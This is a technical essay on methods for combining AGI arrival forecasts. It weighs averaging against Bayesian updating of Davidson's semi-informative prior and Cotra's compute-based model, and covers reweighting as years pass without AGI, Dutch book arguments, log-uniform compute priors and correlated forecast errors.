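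With equal weights, the average therefore keeps at least half of the prior's tail, however far out we look. The prior gives a 6% chance of a wait longer than 10,000 years and the compute model gives practically none, so the average gives 3%. The average reaches a 90% chance of AGI in about the year 4300, while the update reaches it in 2177. Davidson noted the same effect in his report for Coefficient Giving, where his forecast is a weighted sum of several update rules. In the long run, the sum's tail shrinks as slowly as that of the rule with the fewest virtual successes, even if that rule has little weight.

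The average also widens when its members disagree. Its standard deviation is 0.91 on the log scale, slightly more than the prior's, and about 40% of its variance comes from the distance between the two centers. The update's standard deviation is 0.40 and would not change if the centers were twice as far apart.

### Why an update can fall outside its members

The update multiplies the prior probability of each period by a factor that depends on how well the model's central estimate, 29 years, fits an arrival in that period. For arrival between 2050 and 2100, the factor is 3.7. For arrival after 2300, it is 0.05, because a measurement this precise would rarely give 29 years if the true wait were several centuries. For arrival by 2030, it is 0.68, because 29 years is also a poor match for a wait of less than seven. The update therefore lowers the probability of arrival by 2030 from 2.6% to 1.7%,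 even though the model alone gives 8%.

Both forecasts put most of their probability after 2030, and the update counts them as two separate reasons to expect a longer wait, so its probability stays below both of theirs until about 2032. Its tail is also thinner than either forecast's, but on these numbers only for waits of more than about 4,200 years. Any update that multiplies two normal curves has both properties, because the result is narrower than either curve.

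A combined probability can be more extreme than both of its sources. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect synergy and argue that it is desirable. Suppose two doctors start from even odds that a patient has a disease, run separate tests, and each arrive at 80%. Each test has multiplied the odds by 4. If the tests are independent, together they multiply the odds by 16, which gives 94%. Averaging the doctors' probabilities would give only 80%, ignoring the added evidence from the second test. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, build on a proof that, for opinions about objective chances, this kind of rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. The 1.7% is reasonable to the extent that the prior and the compute model rest on separate evidence.

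A milder way to multiply forecasts is to take the square root of the product and rescale it, which gives their geometric mean. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an average as a logical "OR", because it keeps every outcome that is likely under either forecast, and the geometric mean as an "AND", because it favors outcomes that are likely under both. In the example, the geometric mean has the same median as the update but is wider, because it counts each forecast at half strength. It gives 7% by 2030, 33% by 2050, 64% by 2100 and 9% after 2300. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites evidence that geometric pooling typically does better than averaging on real data, perhaps because it gives more weight to an expert's low probabilities. Those data come from questions with known answers, and how far the finding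 applies to AGI is uncertain.

### Which shape is safer?

Razafindralambo and colleagues also proved that, whatever the outcome, the average and the geometric mean of a set of forecasts each score at least as well as the mean of the individual forecasts' scores. The score is the logarithm of the probability density a forecast assigned to the actual outcome. For the average, the result holds because the ordinary mean of two positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean.

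The full update has no such guarantee. If AGI arrived in 2030 or 2523, the update would score worse than the mean of the prior's and the model's scores. Compared with the equal average, the update gives about twice as much probability to arrival in 2071, but half as much to 2030 and a sixth as much to 2523. Using it is therefore a bet that AGI will arrive in the years where the two forecasts overlap. Forecasters who especially want to avoid being badly wrong have a reason to prefer the average, even if they think the update describes the evidence better.

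Averaging provides this safety, but it makes the combined forecast too spread out when the members are calibrated. A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that its 80% ranges contain the outcome 80% of the time. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) strengthened earlier proofs of this result in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. Their examples include one forecaster who knows the true mean for each occasion and another who knows only the long-run distribution. Both are calibrated, but averaging them loses some of the first forecaster's information. Davidson's prior resembles the second forecaster because it deliberately leaves out how AI works.

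Gneiting and Ranjan would ideally combine the information behind the forecasts, but this is usually impossible because forecasters share only their conclusions. Davidson and Cotra published their reasoning at length, so their readers are better placed than most to try it.

The extra spread from averaging can help if the individual forecasts are overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites theoretical and empirical work in which averages of overconfident forecasts were better calibrated than the individual forecasts. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) also calls the added spread desirable in that case. The choice of method therefore depends partly on whether Cotra's stated range is too narrow. If it is, a forecaster can either average or update with a larger error for the model.

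### Changing the assumptions

The next table varies the weights, the model's error and the fit to the prior. Each row keeps the original settings except for the changes listed.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | After 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 25% on the compute model | 4% | 19% | 37% | 43% |
| Average, 91% on the compute model | 8% | 44% | 78% | 6% |
| Average, wider prior | 7% | 30% | 52% | 34% |
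| Update, model's deviation 0.6 | 3% | 22% | 56% | 10% |
| Update, model's deviation 0.9 | 3% | 17% | 41% | 26% |
| Update, wider prior | 4% | 35% | 75% | 2% |
| Update, wider prior, model's deviation 0.9 | 8% | 26% | 48% | 25% |

The weights of 25% and 91% are the lowest and highest among Epoch AI's eight respondents, once we leave out the other three models and rescale. Moving from one to the other changes the probability for 2100 by 41 percentage points, while switching from the equal average to the original update changes it by only 18. Epoch AI found its combined dates even more sensitive to the method than to the weights, but in this example the weights matter more for 2100. The tail is different, since even with 91% on the compute model, the average leaves 6% after 2300, twice as much as the original update.

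A deviation of 0.9, about double the one fitted to Cotra's curve, makes the compute model no more reliable than the prior. An error this large is worth considering because data and practice environments might run short, which would delay AGI, and because, as Karnofsky points out, researchers might find a far more efficient method than the brute-force training in Cotra's estimate.

With this larger error, the probability of AGI by 2100 falls from 70% to 41%, below the 52% given by the average. The two methods give the same probability for 2100 when the deviation is about 0.65. Which method gives the higher probability of AGI this century therefore depends on how accurate the forecaster thinks the compute model is.

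The near-term gap is also sensitive to the width of the prior and the model's deviation. With the original prior, the update falls below both members in 2030 only if the model's deviation is less than about 0.58. With the wider prior, which fits the published figure for 2030, and a deviation of 0.44, the update gives 4%, still below the members' 6% and 8%. But with the wider prior and a deviation of 0.9, the update gives 8%, slightly more than the average. The original 1.7% therefore does not show that updating always makes AGI look less likely in the next few years.

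The methods differ more consistently in the long tail. In every comparison in the tables that uses the same prior and equal weights, the average gives arrival after 2300 more probability than the update does. With the original prior, this reverses only when the model's deviation reaches about 1, at which point the forecaster trusts the compute model less than the prior. The gap is already small at 0.9, where the update gives 26% and the average gives 29%.

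A forecaster who doubts the model could apply the larger deviation to the average too, but widening a curve on the log scale makes very short waits more likely as well as very long ones. Cotra's model would then give a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, and the equal average would rise from 5% to 14%, simply because the forecaster had become less sure of the model. That result is strange, since few of the reasons for doubting the model suggest that AGI is only a few years away.

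Cotra's own doubts mostly point toward a narrower curve. According to Epoch AI's summary, she thought her model overstated the probability of arrival by early dates, because unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could slow progress. She thought it understated the probability of arrival by late dates, because researchers would probably find routes other than scaling up the algorithms of 2020. Both corrections move probability toward the middle of the range. The original update does too, but because the prior and the model overlap there. If her corrections are right, a forecaster should apply them to the model before combining it with anything else.

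### Power laws and the chance of never

The fitted prior only approximates Davidson's, which has a power-law tail. Under the power law, the chance of waiting longer than a given time roughly halves each time a long wait doubles, while under the fitted curve it falls by a larger proportion with each doubling. The two stay close even for very long waits. Both give about a 57% chance that the wait lasts past the year 2300, and just under a 0.4% chance that it lasts more than 100,000 years. For a wait of more than a million years, the power law gives more than four times the fitted curve's probability. Other versions of Davidson's prior have much heavier tails than the one fitted here, and the fit doesn't capture them.

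Davidson rejected a normal distribution over the number of years until AGI. Its tail is so thin that, after enough years, each further year of failure would make forecasters more confident of success in the next. A normal distribution over the logarithm of that number avoids this, because the yearly chance of success eventually falls. He thought such a curve could be reasonable for researcher-years or computation if forecasters had an end-point, meaning an amount by which they were confident AGI would have arrived. The evolution anchor might supply one for computation, but there is no comparable limit for the number of years.

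The power law has a lasting effect on the average, because the average keeps a fixed share of the prior's tail. It has almost no effect on the update as long as the model's errors are normal. With a deviation of 0.44, a central answer of 29 years is about 460 times less probable if the true wait is 1,000 years than if it is 29, and about 17 million times less probable if the true wait is 10,000 years. These factors quickly outweigh the prior's tail, which only halves each time the wait doubles.

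Nobody should be that sure of how a compute model goes wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is useless, and that, judging by the prior, a useless model is as likely to give this answer as a working one. The posterior is then 80% the original update and 20% the prior. The probability of AGI after 2300 rises from 3% to 14%, while the probability by 2030 rises only from 1.7% to 1.9%. The update also keeps a fifth of the prior's tail, however far out, as an average would. This seems a better way to allow for a failed model than widening its error, because it doesn't add probability to the next few years unless the prior already puts it there.

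Cotra gives a 10% probability that every anchor is too low, and that figure could be used in the same way. If we treat it as a 10% chance that her model is uninformative, the probability that AGI arrives after 2300 is 8%.

The probability that AGI never arrives must be calculated separately, because "never" is not a point on a scale of years. Suppose the prior puts it at 12%, which is about what Davidson's initial 10% becomes after the failures up to 2020 in his calendar-year case. Averaging that equally with a model that assigns it zero gives 6%. If the prior is instead updated on the model's answer, the result depends on how probable that answer would be if AGI were impossible, compared with its probability if AGI is possible, averaged over all the waits the prior allows. If the two probabilities are equal, the 12% stays the same. If the first is a tenth of the second, the 12% falls to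 about 1%.

The probability that AGI never arrives could even rise. Forecasters might think that a compute model would give dates clustered just as tightly around 2052 if AGI were impossible, since chip prices would still fall and brains would still have the same number of synapses. In that case, the probability rises from 12% to 37%. Under the noisy-measurement assumption, a true wait of several centuries would have shown up in the model's answer, so the answer counts heavily against long waits but not at all against "never". This is hard to defend, because a model that would give the same dates if AGI were impossible would probably also give them if AGI needed a thousand years of further discoveries. Epoch AI suggests that the long tails of outside-view forecasts mostly correspond to futures like the latter, in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody yet foresees.

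### Planning for a decade or a century

The equal average gives a 9% chance of AGI by 2033, ten years after 2023, and the original update gives 4%. Under the other assumptions in the last table about the prior and the model's error, equal averages and updates give between 5% and 12%. Whether the difference matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss if AGI arrived by 2033. It is worth buying at any probability above 2%, so a planner using either method would buy it. If it would prevent only a $15 million loss, the probability would have to be above about 7%, so a planner would buy it using the equal average but not the original update.

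A planner who agrees with Davidson that the prior's near-term probabilities are too high should lower them before using either method, because averaging carries half of any excess into the result.

In the original example, the choice of method hardly matters to a planner concerned with 2050, since the results are 29% and 26%. It can matter a great deal over a century or more. Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to spend its endowment by 2100 or keep some of it for problems that people will face in 2300 if they still have no AGI. The equal average gives a 29% chance that there is still no AGI in 2300, which could justify a substantial reserve. The original update gives 3%, so most of the reserve would look wasted. Raising the model's deviation to 0.9 brings the update's figure to 26%, so the foundation would learn more by investigating how wrong compute models can be than by debating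 whether to average or update.

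## Whether the weights should change as years pass without AGI

Every year without AGI tests the models in an average, because each gave some probability to AGI having arrived by then. Cotra's model gives a 53% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by 2050, and Davidson's prior gives an 89% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then. If 2050 passes without either, Davidson's will have been the better prediction, but an average with fixed weights would not reflect that. Davidson also had to decide whether to change the weights within his own prior, which averages several update rules. At first he thought changing them was optional and that fixed weights might even be better, but he changed his mind after working through an example about a button.

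### The red button

In his report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson imagines a red button and a coin toss whose result is hidden. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound. If it landed tails, the chance is 1%. The chance of a sound on the first press is therefore 40.5%. If that press is silent, the probability of heads drops from 50% to 17%, because silence is less likely after heads than after tails. The chance of a sound on the next press is then 14%.

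A second version shows that fixed weights lead to a contradiction. Under one theory, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and under the other, the button never makes one. Alex puts 50% on each theory and never changes these weights. Because he is 50% confident that the button is permanently silent, he must think the chance of a sound within three presses is at most 50%. But he also gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, however many silent presses came before it. The chance of three silent presses is then 0.75³, or 42%, so the chance of at least one sound is 58%.

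Alex's starting weights give an answer of 43.75%, half the first theory's 87.5%. He could also reach the same answer one press at a time by letting the weights change. The first theory's weight would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 after one silent press and to 1/5 after two, so the chances for the three presses would be 25%, 17% and 10%.

A bookmaker who knows how Alex thinks can make him lose money for certain over two presses, using a set of bets that philosophers call a Dutch book. Alex's starting weights imply a 37.5% chance of a sound within two presses, so he will sell, for $37.50, a ticket that pays $100 if there is one. He gives the first press a 25% chance of making a sound, so he will also pay $18.75 for a ticket that pays $75 if it does. If the first press is silent, he still gives the second a 25% chance, so he pays $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if the second press makes a sound. Whether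 the sound comes on the first press, on the second or not at all, Alex loses $6.25, even though each price looked fair to him when he agreed to it.

The weights need to change even though semi-informative priors already lower their own estimates after each failure. Davidson checked this by replacing the first theory with Laplace's rule, under which each silent press makes a sound on the next one less likely. Fixed equal weights then give a 51% chance of a sound within four presses, still above the 50% limit. The same problem affects forecasts of AGI. With fixed weights, averaging each rule's probability of AGI by 2022 gives a different answer from averaging the rules for 2021 and then again for 2022.

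### What updating does to Davidson's prior

Davidson calculated the effect for several sets of first-trial probabilities, using calendar-year trials from 1956 and one virtual success. Each set starts with equal weights.

| First-trial probabilities | AGI by 2036, fixed weights | AGI by 2036, updated weights | Weights in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 | 9.5% | 5.4% | 7%, 36%, 56% |
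| 1/10, 1/100 | 13% | 10% | 17%, 83% |
| 1/100, 1/1000 | 5.2% | 4.4% | 39%, 61% |
| 1/1000, 1/10,000 | 0.82% | 0.80% | 49%, 51% |

In the first row, 64 consecutive failures had only a 12% chance under the rule that starts at 1/10, but a 94% chance under the rule that starts at 1/1000. The 1/10 rule therefore loses most of its weight. Because it also gives by far the highest chance of AGI by 2036, at 18%, the average falls considerably. In the third row, both rules lie within Davidson's preferred range and neither made the failures very unlikely, so updating lowers the result by less than one percentage point.

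A late starting date nearly removes the effect, because the rule then counts fewer failures. Davidson averaged his central calendar-year rule with an optimistic one based on researcher-years. Updating lowered the probability of AGI by 2036 from 7.6% to 6.8% when the optimistic rule started in 1956, but only from 9.9% to 9.7% when it started in 2000. He also tried a rule that counts trials only once a training run exceeds about 10²¹ FLOP. That rule had so few failures by 2020 that it gained weight, and updating raised the average from 13% to 14%.

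Changing the weights also makes the whole forecast respond more strongly to years without AGI. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and half a virtual success, a century without AGI lowers the yearly chance of AGI to 1/500. If the forecaster instead starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/200 and 1/600, which also average 1/300, the yearly chance falls to 1/550. Someone who thought the fall to 1/500 was about right should therefore use slightly more virtual successes when averaging several rules. Davidson put the increase at about 0.15 in this example.

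Ruling out AGI by 2025 lowers Davidson's full forecast for AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%, mostly because the second figure covers eleven years instead of sixteen. The average yearly chance falls by a little less than a fifth, from about 0.52% to 0.43%, and some of that may come from his forecasts of research inputs. In the simple calendar-year version, almost all of the drop comes from the shorter period. The probability by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, while the chance for the next single year only falls from 1/364 to 1/369. Since 2025 ended without AGI, his prior now gives 4.6% for 2036, if we leave its forecasts of inputs unchanged.

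### Reweighting Epoch AI's average

The rule for updating the weights of an average is simple. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, show that updating a weighted average of distributions produces another weighted average, in which each member's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to the evidence. When the evidence is that AGI has not arrived by year *t*, the new weight of model *i* is

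*w*ᵢ × (1 − *F*ᵢ(*t*)) / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × (1 − *F*ⱼ(*t*))

where *w*ᵢ is its old weight and *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability it gave to arrival by then. The sum in the denominator runs over all the models and makes the new weights add up to one.

Davidson warned that a forecaster should choose the initial weights as if the failures had not happened yet. Lowering a rule's initial weight because it gave early AGI a high probability, and then updating on the failures, would count them twice. Epoch AI's staff gave their weights around the end of 2022, knowing that AGI had not arrived, so only the years since then should change them. The next table applies the formula to their mean weights and assumes that all of each model's probability falls in those later years, which is close enough for this purpose.

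| AGI has not arrived by | Biological anchors | Semi-informative prior | Growth modes | Insights | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2030 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2050 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 2100 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Each year without AGI provides only a little evidence about which model is better. Cotra's model gives a 92% chance of no transformative AI by 2030, and Davidson's prior gives a 94% chance of no AGI by then, so reaching 2030 without either would tell us almost nothing about which to prefer. Davidson's prior would overtake Cotra's model in weight only in about 2052, her model's median arrival date. AGI's arrival could tell us much more, because Cotra's model gives nearly eight times as much probability as Davidson's prior to arrival between 2030 and 2050, but we would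 no longer need the forecast once AGI had arrived.

Fixed weights do little harm while the models agree about how likely it is that AGI has not arrived. According to *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), a weighted average of experts' forecasts is the same whether a decision maker averages or updates first, if the experts gave the observed event the same probability. The models give nearly the same probability to AGI not arriving by 2030. If it has not arrived by then, the chance it arrives by 2050 is 24% with either the original weights or the updated ones. If it has not arrived by 2050, the chance it arrives by 2100 is 37% with the original weights and 31% with the updated ones.

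Epoch AI's average leads to the same contradiction as the button if the weights stay fixed. Multiplying the original weights by the models' probabilities gives a 51% chance of arrival by 2100. A forecaster who works in three stages, returning to the original weights in 2030 and 2050, gets 55%. The four-point difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about what the original weights should have been.

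Decades without AGI would not settle the staff's disagreements either. If the century ends without AGI, the respondent who gave Cotra's model a weight of 0.83 should still give it 0.59, and the one who gave it 0.14 should give it about 0.05.

If non-arrival is the only evidence, the weight would eventually go to whichever model has the longest tail, simply because it predicted a long wait, even if its account of AI research is poor. At the speeds in the table, this would not become a problem until later centuries.

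### Choosing new weights each year

In practice, forecasters usually rethink their weights instead of applying a formula to the old ones. A forecaster who does this can reply to Davidson that the new weights reflect everything learned during the year, and that the non-arrival of AGI is only a small part of it. Someone who gives Cotra's model a weight of 0.50 two years in a row may have found other evidence that happened to cancel out the effect of another year without AGI.

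The betting argument applies to a policy of fixed weights, so it doesn't apply to this forecaster, who simply reconsiders the weights each year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the general version, which concerns anyone who plans to depart from Bayes' rule, to David Lewis. It also gives Bas van Fraassen's reply that the bookmaker can guarantee a profit only if the person has committed in advance to a particular way of departing from the rule. Alex loses because the bookmaker knows from the start that Alex will price the second press at 25%. If Alex might choose any weights after a silent press, the bookmaker can't be sure of buying and selling the right tickets. In some cases a side bet on whether Alex sticks to his usual practice would restore the profit, but only if he has a definite probability of doing so.

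A related difficulty is that the theorems behind the argument assume that the things a person might learn are mutually exclusive, as Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*. This holds in the button example, because each press is either silent or not. It can fail over a year of AI research, when a forecaster might learn only that AGI has not arrived, or that and a hundred other facts. The theorems can still apply if we treat each complete set of facts as a separate possibility, but then the forecaster has to update on the whole set, and the formula for non-arrival no longer settles the new weights.

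This defense allows weights to change for almost any reason, so it helps to calculate how strong the other evidence would have to be. To still give Cotra's model a weight of 0.50 in 2030, the mean respondent would need evidence only about 4% more probable under her model than under the alternatives combined. The evidence would have to be 1.7 times as probable for the same weight in 2050, and about 3.5 times as probable in 2100. A forecaster who has kept the same weight for decades should be able to say what that evidence was. Over a few years, the evidence required is so weak that nobody could tell from an unchanged weight whether a forecaster had considered new evidence or ignored it.

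The forecasting team Samotsvety (2023) updated its AGI dates in January 2023 at Epoch AI's request. It forecast when an AI could pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell the AI from a highly capable person who can consult experts. The new dates were considerably earlier than its September 2022 dates, and Epoch AI attributed much of the change to a shift from outside-view models to inside-view ones. Four months without AGI could not have caused that shift, because non-arrival is slight evidence for the outside views. The shift must have come from other evidence or from reconsidering old evidence, and readers usually can't tell which from a published forecast.

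Weights can also change when somebody invents a new model. *New theory about old evidence. A framework for open-minded Bayesianism* reserves some probability for theories that nobody has thought of yet, and proposes a second rule, besides Bayes' rule, for when one of them appears. The new theory's probability comes from that reserve, and the ratios among the old theories stay the same. Epoch AI's rescaled weights have no such reserve, so a weight of 0.20 for a new model would have to come from the other models. Keeping the ratios fixed would lower Cotra's model from 0.50 to 0.40 and Davidson's from 0.28 to about 0.22, even without new evidence against either. The forecaster would need a further reason to change the ratio between them.

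### What remains in dispute

An average with updated weights is a fully Bayesian response to AGI's non-arrival, because the average serves as the prior and applying Bayes' rule to it gives the new weights. This also makes the weights easier to interpret. Evans and Guo treat a weight as a belief about how well one distribution represents reasonable opinion compared with the others, so the forecaster doesn't have to suppose that exactly one distribution is true.

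A forecaster who wants to keep the weights fixed could instead use the geometric mean, whose weights stay the same when new evidence arrives. But the geometric mean gives a year zero probability if any forecast with positive weight does, so Davidson's 10% weight on AGI being impossible would rule out AGI in every year.

Evans and Guo's simple rule requires the forecasters to agree on how probable the evidence would be if they knew the true answer. They all agree when the evidence is that AGI has not yet arrived. If AGI is going to arrive in 2060, the chance of reaching the end of 2050 without it is one. Most other evidence does not meet the requirement. Two people who both assume that AGI will arrive in 2060 may still disagree about how capable AI should be in 2030, and therefore about how to interpret its actual abilities that year.

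Updating the weights does not resolve the other dispute, which is over the role of the compute model. Suppose AGI has not arrived by 2050 in the earlier example, which combined curves fitted to the two forecasts. If the weights start equal and then change, the average gives a 33% chance of arrival by 2100, compared with 41% if they stay fixed. Treating Cotra's model as a noisy measurement and updating on it gives 59%, so changing the weights moves the average further from that result.

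The results differ because the average treats the compute model as a hypothesis that can lose credibility, while the update treats it as a measurement of known accuracy. In the update, decades without AGI rule out the early dates but do not reduce trust in the measurement. A forecaster can avoid this problem by allowing a 20% chance that the compute model is useless. If AGI did not arrive, that chance would rise to 23% by 2050 and to about 40% by 2100, just as the weights of an average would shift.

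## Evidence that the prior and the compute model share

Davidson and Cotra were colleagues, and his prior uses some of her numbers. This overlap affects both ways of combining the forecasts. A weighted average hedges against a mistake only if at least one of the forecasts is free of it, and a Bayesian update is correct only if the prior doesn't already include the new evidence.

### Where the inputs overlap

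Most of the overlap is in the trials that Davidson defined by computation. As he explains in his report for Coefficient Giving, he took price data from Cotra's draft, in which the price of computation fell by a factor of 10¹¹ between 1956 and 2020. He also based a further hundredfold fall by 2036 on her projections. The $100 billion training run in his high-spending case comes from the top of her tentative forecast. They differ more on spending after 2036, which stays constant in his central forecast but keeps growing in hers.

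He also used two biological estimates. Joe Carlsmith, another colleague, had estimated that matching the brain takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the figure Cotra's model also starts from. At that rate, a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years and 10²¹ in two weeks. The other estimate is Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP for all of evolution.

Davidson turned these into two rules. The lifetime rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, and the evolution rule gives it the same chance by 10⁴¹ FLOP. The evolution rule counts no trials below 10²¹ FLOP, on the argument that developers would have to run an AGI for at least two weeks to debug it. Despite its higher threshold, the evolution rule gives the higher probability of AGI by 2036, about 17% compared with 12%. This is because the lifetime rule had already given AGI about even odds of arriving by 2020, so AGI's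 failure to arrive greatly lowers that rule's later forecast, while the evolution rule had hardly any failed trials to count.

Davidson put 30% of the initial weight in his central forecast on rules based on computation. Half of that is on the evolution rule, according to Coefficient Giving's notes on the inputs. He admitted that using biological estimates "departs somewhat from the spirit of the report". He included them because their conclusions were broadly similar to those of his other methods, which seemed to make the findings more robust.

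That agreement is weaker support than it looks because all his computation rules use the same forecasts of prices and spending. The biological estimates separately supply the first-trial probability, which is about 1.5 times his central value. This somewhat corroborates the prior, but it can't also count as independent agreement with Cotra, whose model uses the same biology.

### Spreading ignorance over the requirement

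Davidson also tried a third way of combining the two kinds of forecast. Like the compute model, it starts from how much computation AGI requires, but it assumes almost complete ignorance about that amount between two limits. It then uses projections of prices and spending to convert the amount into dates. This method needs neither a weight for each forecast nor a likelihood.

The limits are 10²¹ FLOP, two weeks of a brain's activity, and 10⁴¹ FLOP, the evolution estimate. There are twenty factors of ten between them. Davidson reserved 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more than the upper limit and spread the other 80% evenly, so each factor of ten started with 4%. This is a log-uniform distribution, meaning that it is uniform over the logarithm of the requirement. If training runs have already covered *k* factors of ten without producing AGI, the chance that the next one will is

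0.04 / (1 − 0.04*k*)

He counts 2.7 factors of ten as ruled out by 2020, which raises the 4% to about 4.5%. His low-spending case covers another 3.3 by 2036, which gives a 15% chance of AGI, and his high-spending case covers 6.3, which gives 28%.

The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in 2026 was for the language model Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 5.7 factors of ten above the lower limit, so the chance for the next factor of ten rises to 5.2%. If a run has since reached 10²⁷ FLOP, the chance is 5.3%. The chance that AGI needs more compute than the evolution estimate has risen from 20% to 26%.

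Under this model, failure raises the probability that the next tenfold increase in compute will produce AGI, whereas in the semi-informative prior it lowers the probability that the next trial will. The chance for the last factor of ten below 10⁴¹ FLOP would be 17%. Davidson preferred the log-uniform version for anyone confident that AGI would arrive before training runs reached the evolution estimate, because his usual framework can't make good use of such an end-point.

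Assuming ignorance about how much computation AGI requires, rather than about when it arrives, makes a large difference. Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, the log-uniform model gives AGI about a 3.6% chance of arriving in the next year, compared with about 0.27% under the calendar-year prior. Slower growth would narrow the gap but not close it. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity for an AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If training runs grew at that rate, the log-uniform model would give 2.7%.

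Davidson's 2020 calculation stopped at 2036. The next table extends it with rough arithmetic from Cotra's trends. The second row counts only cheaper hardware and higher spending. The third also counts better algorithms, as Cotra's model does.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's prior | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Log-uniform, hardware and spending | 19% | 38% | about 50% |
| Log-uniform, with better algorithms | 25% | 55% | 78% |
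| Cotra's model | 8% | 47% | 78% |

For 2050 and 2100, the hardware-and-spending version falls between the two published forecasts. For 2030, both versions give more than twice as much probability as either forecast. An even spread represents ignorance about the compute requirement, and it gives as much weight to the range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP, which is affordable early, as to the range from 10³⁴ to 10³⁸. Most of Cotra's biological anchors have medians of 10³² FLOP or more, so they give AGI a lower near-term probability than an even spread does.

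Better algorithms should be counted if the limits are for the computation AGI would require with the algorithms of 2020. If the limits are for the best method anyone will find, they already allow for better algorithms, and counting those again would be a mistake. Davidson used only the amount of computation and did not count better algorithms.

The even spread is also open to question. The evolution estimate indicates how much compute a search resembling evolution might need, and training a neural network is a different method. A neural network might reach AGI at 10²⁸ FLOP or stop improving long before that, and neither possibility obviously depends on how much compute evolution used. The best defense of an even spread over the logarithm is that it is a reasonable first guess about a number when we know only two distant limits, so anyone who knows more about neural networks should depart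 from it.

The upper limit has less effect than this objection may imply. Raising or lowering 10⁴¹ a thousandfold only moves the 15% probability for 2036 to 13% or 18%, while the choice between Davidson's two spending cases nearly doubles it. An error in the spending forecast would also affect Cotra's dates, so it is the more serious shared source of error.

### Less variety in an average

Averaging forecasts is still valid when they share inputs, because the law of total probability doesn't require them to be independent. But the average protects against error less than you would expect from the weights. If the price of computation stopped falling, Cotra's dates and Davidson's computation rules would both turn out too early, and only Davidson's other rules would be unaffected.

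Davidson's prior puts 30% of its weight on computation. Adding that share to Cotra's model means that about 58% of the average under Epoch AI's mean weights depends on projections of computing prices. For half of an average of just the two to rest on other evidence, Davidson's prior would need a weight of 0.71, because only 70% of it rests on such evidence.

The overlap is larger for the near term. Before any reweighting, computation accounts for 4.5 percentage points of Davidson's 8.1% probability of AGI by 2036. Computation also helps explain why his prior and Cotra's model give similar probabilities for 2030, 6% and 8% respectively. With only calendar-year trials, and his usual 10% probability that AGI is impossible, the prior gives 2.4%. A reader who treated the two published figures as independent estimates would be too confident in them.

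Replying to Sevilla's post announcing the review, a reader named Lizka wished it were easier to tell how independent the models are. The averaging formula doesn't help, because it can account for overlap only through the weights, which each respondent chose by judgment.

### Counting evidence twice in an update

Overlap is a more direct problem for an update, which multiplies the prior by a likelihood. Davidson's weighted figure for 2036 is 5.1% without the computation rules and 8.1% with them, so including them multiplies the odds by about 1.6. If a compute model contained only the evidence already in those rules, a forecaster who updated on it would multiply the odds by about 1.6 again and reach 12.5% without learning anything new.

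Both forecasts also already allow for the failure to build AGI by 2020, so combining them counts that evidence twice and makes AGI look slightly less likely soon. Cotra's correction for the failure removed less than 7% of her total probability, and the same evidence lowered Davidson's sixteen-year probability by less than a percentage point in his central calendar-year case.

If both forecasts are estimates of the logarithm of the wait, precision weighting can allow for errors they share. Let σ₀ be the prior's standard deviation, σ the compute model's, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The prior's weight is then

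(σ² − ρσ₀σ) / (σ₀² + σ² − 2ρσ₀σ)

and the compute model gets the rest. The variance of the result is

σ₀²σ²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₀² + σ² − 2ρσ₀σ)

When ρ is zero, these are the formulas for independent errors. The next table uses the curves fitted earlier, with deviations of 0.9 and 0.44 and time measured from 2023.

| Correlation | Prior's weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
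| 0 | 19% | 1.7% | 26% | 70% | 2071 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 2.5% | 30% | 72% | 2068 |
| 0.25 | 12% | 4% | 35% | 75% | 2062 |
| 0.49 | 0% | 8% | 47% | 83% | 2052 |
| 0.7 | −19% | 17% | 67% | 93% | 2041 |

The prior's weight reaches zero when ρ equals σ/σ₀, which is 0.44/0.9, or 0.49. The prior then contains all of the compute model's error plus some of its own, so it adds nothing to the model. In the odds example, the compute model added nothing to the prior, so the right answer was to keep the prior. Ignoring overlap can therefore make the updated forecast too early or too late, depending on which forecast has the extra information.

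If the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is above 0.49, the noisier forecast gets a negative weight, and the combined median is earlier than either forecast's. This is logical because, if the forecasts share most of their errors and the noisier one gives the later date, a shared error has probably pushed both too late. But the conclusion depends on knowing the correlation precisely, which nobody does, so it would be more sensible not to let the weight go below zero.

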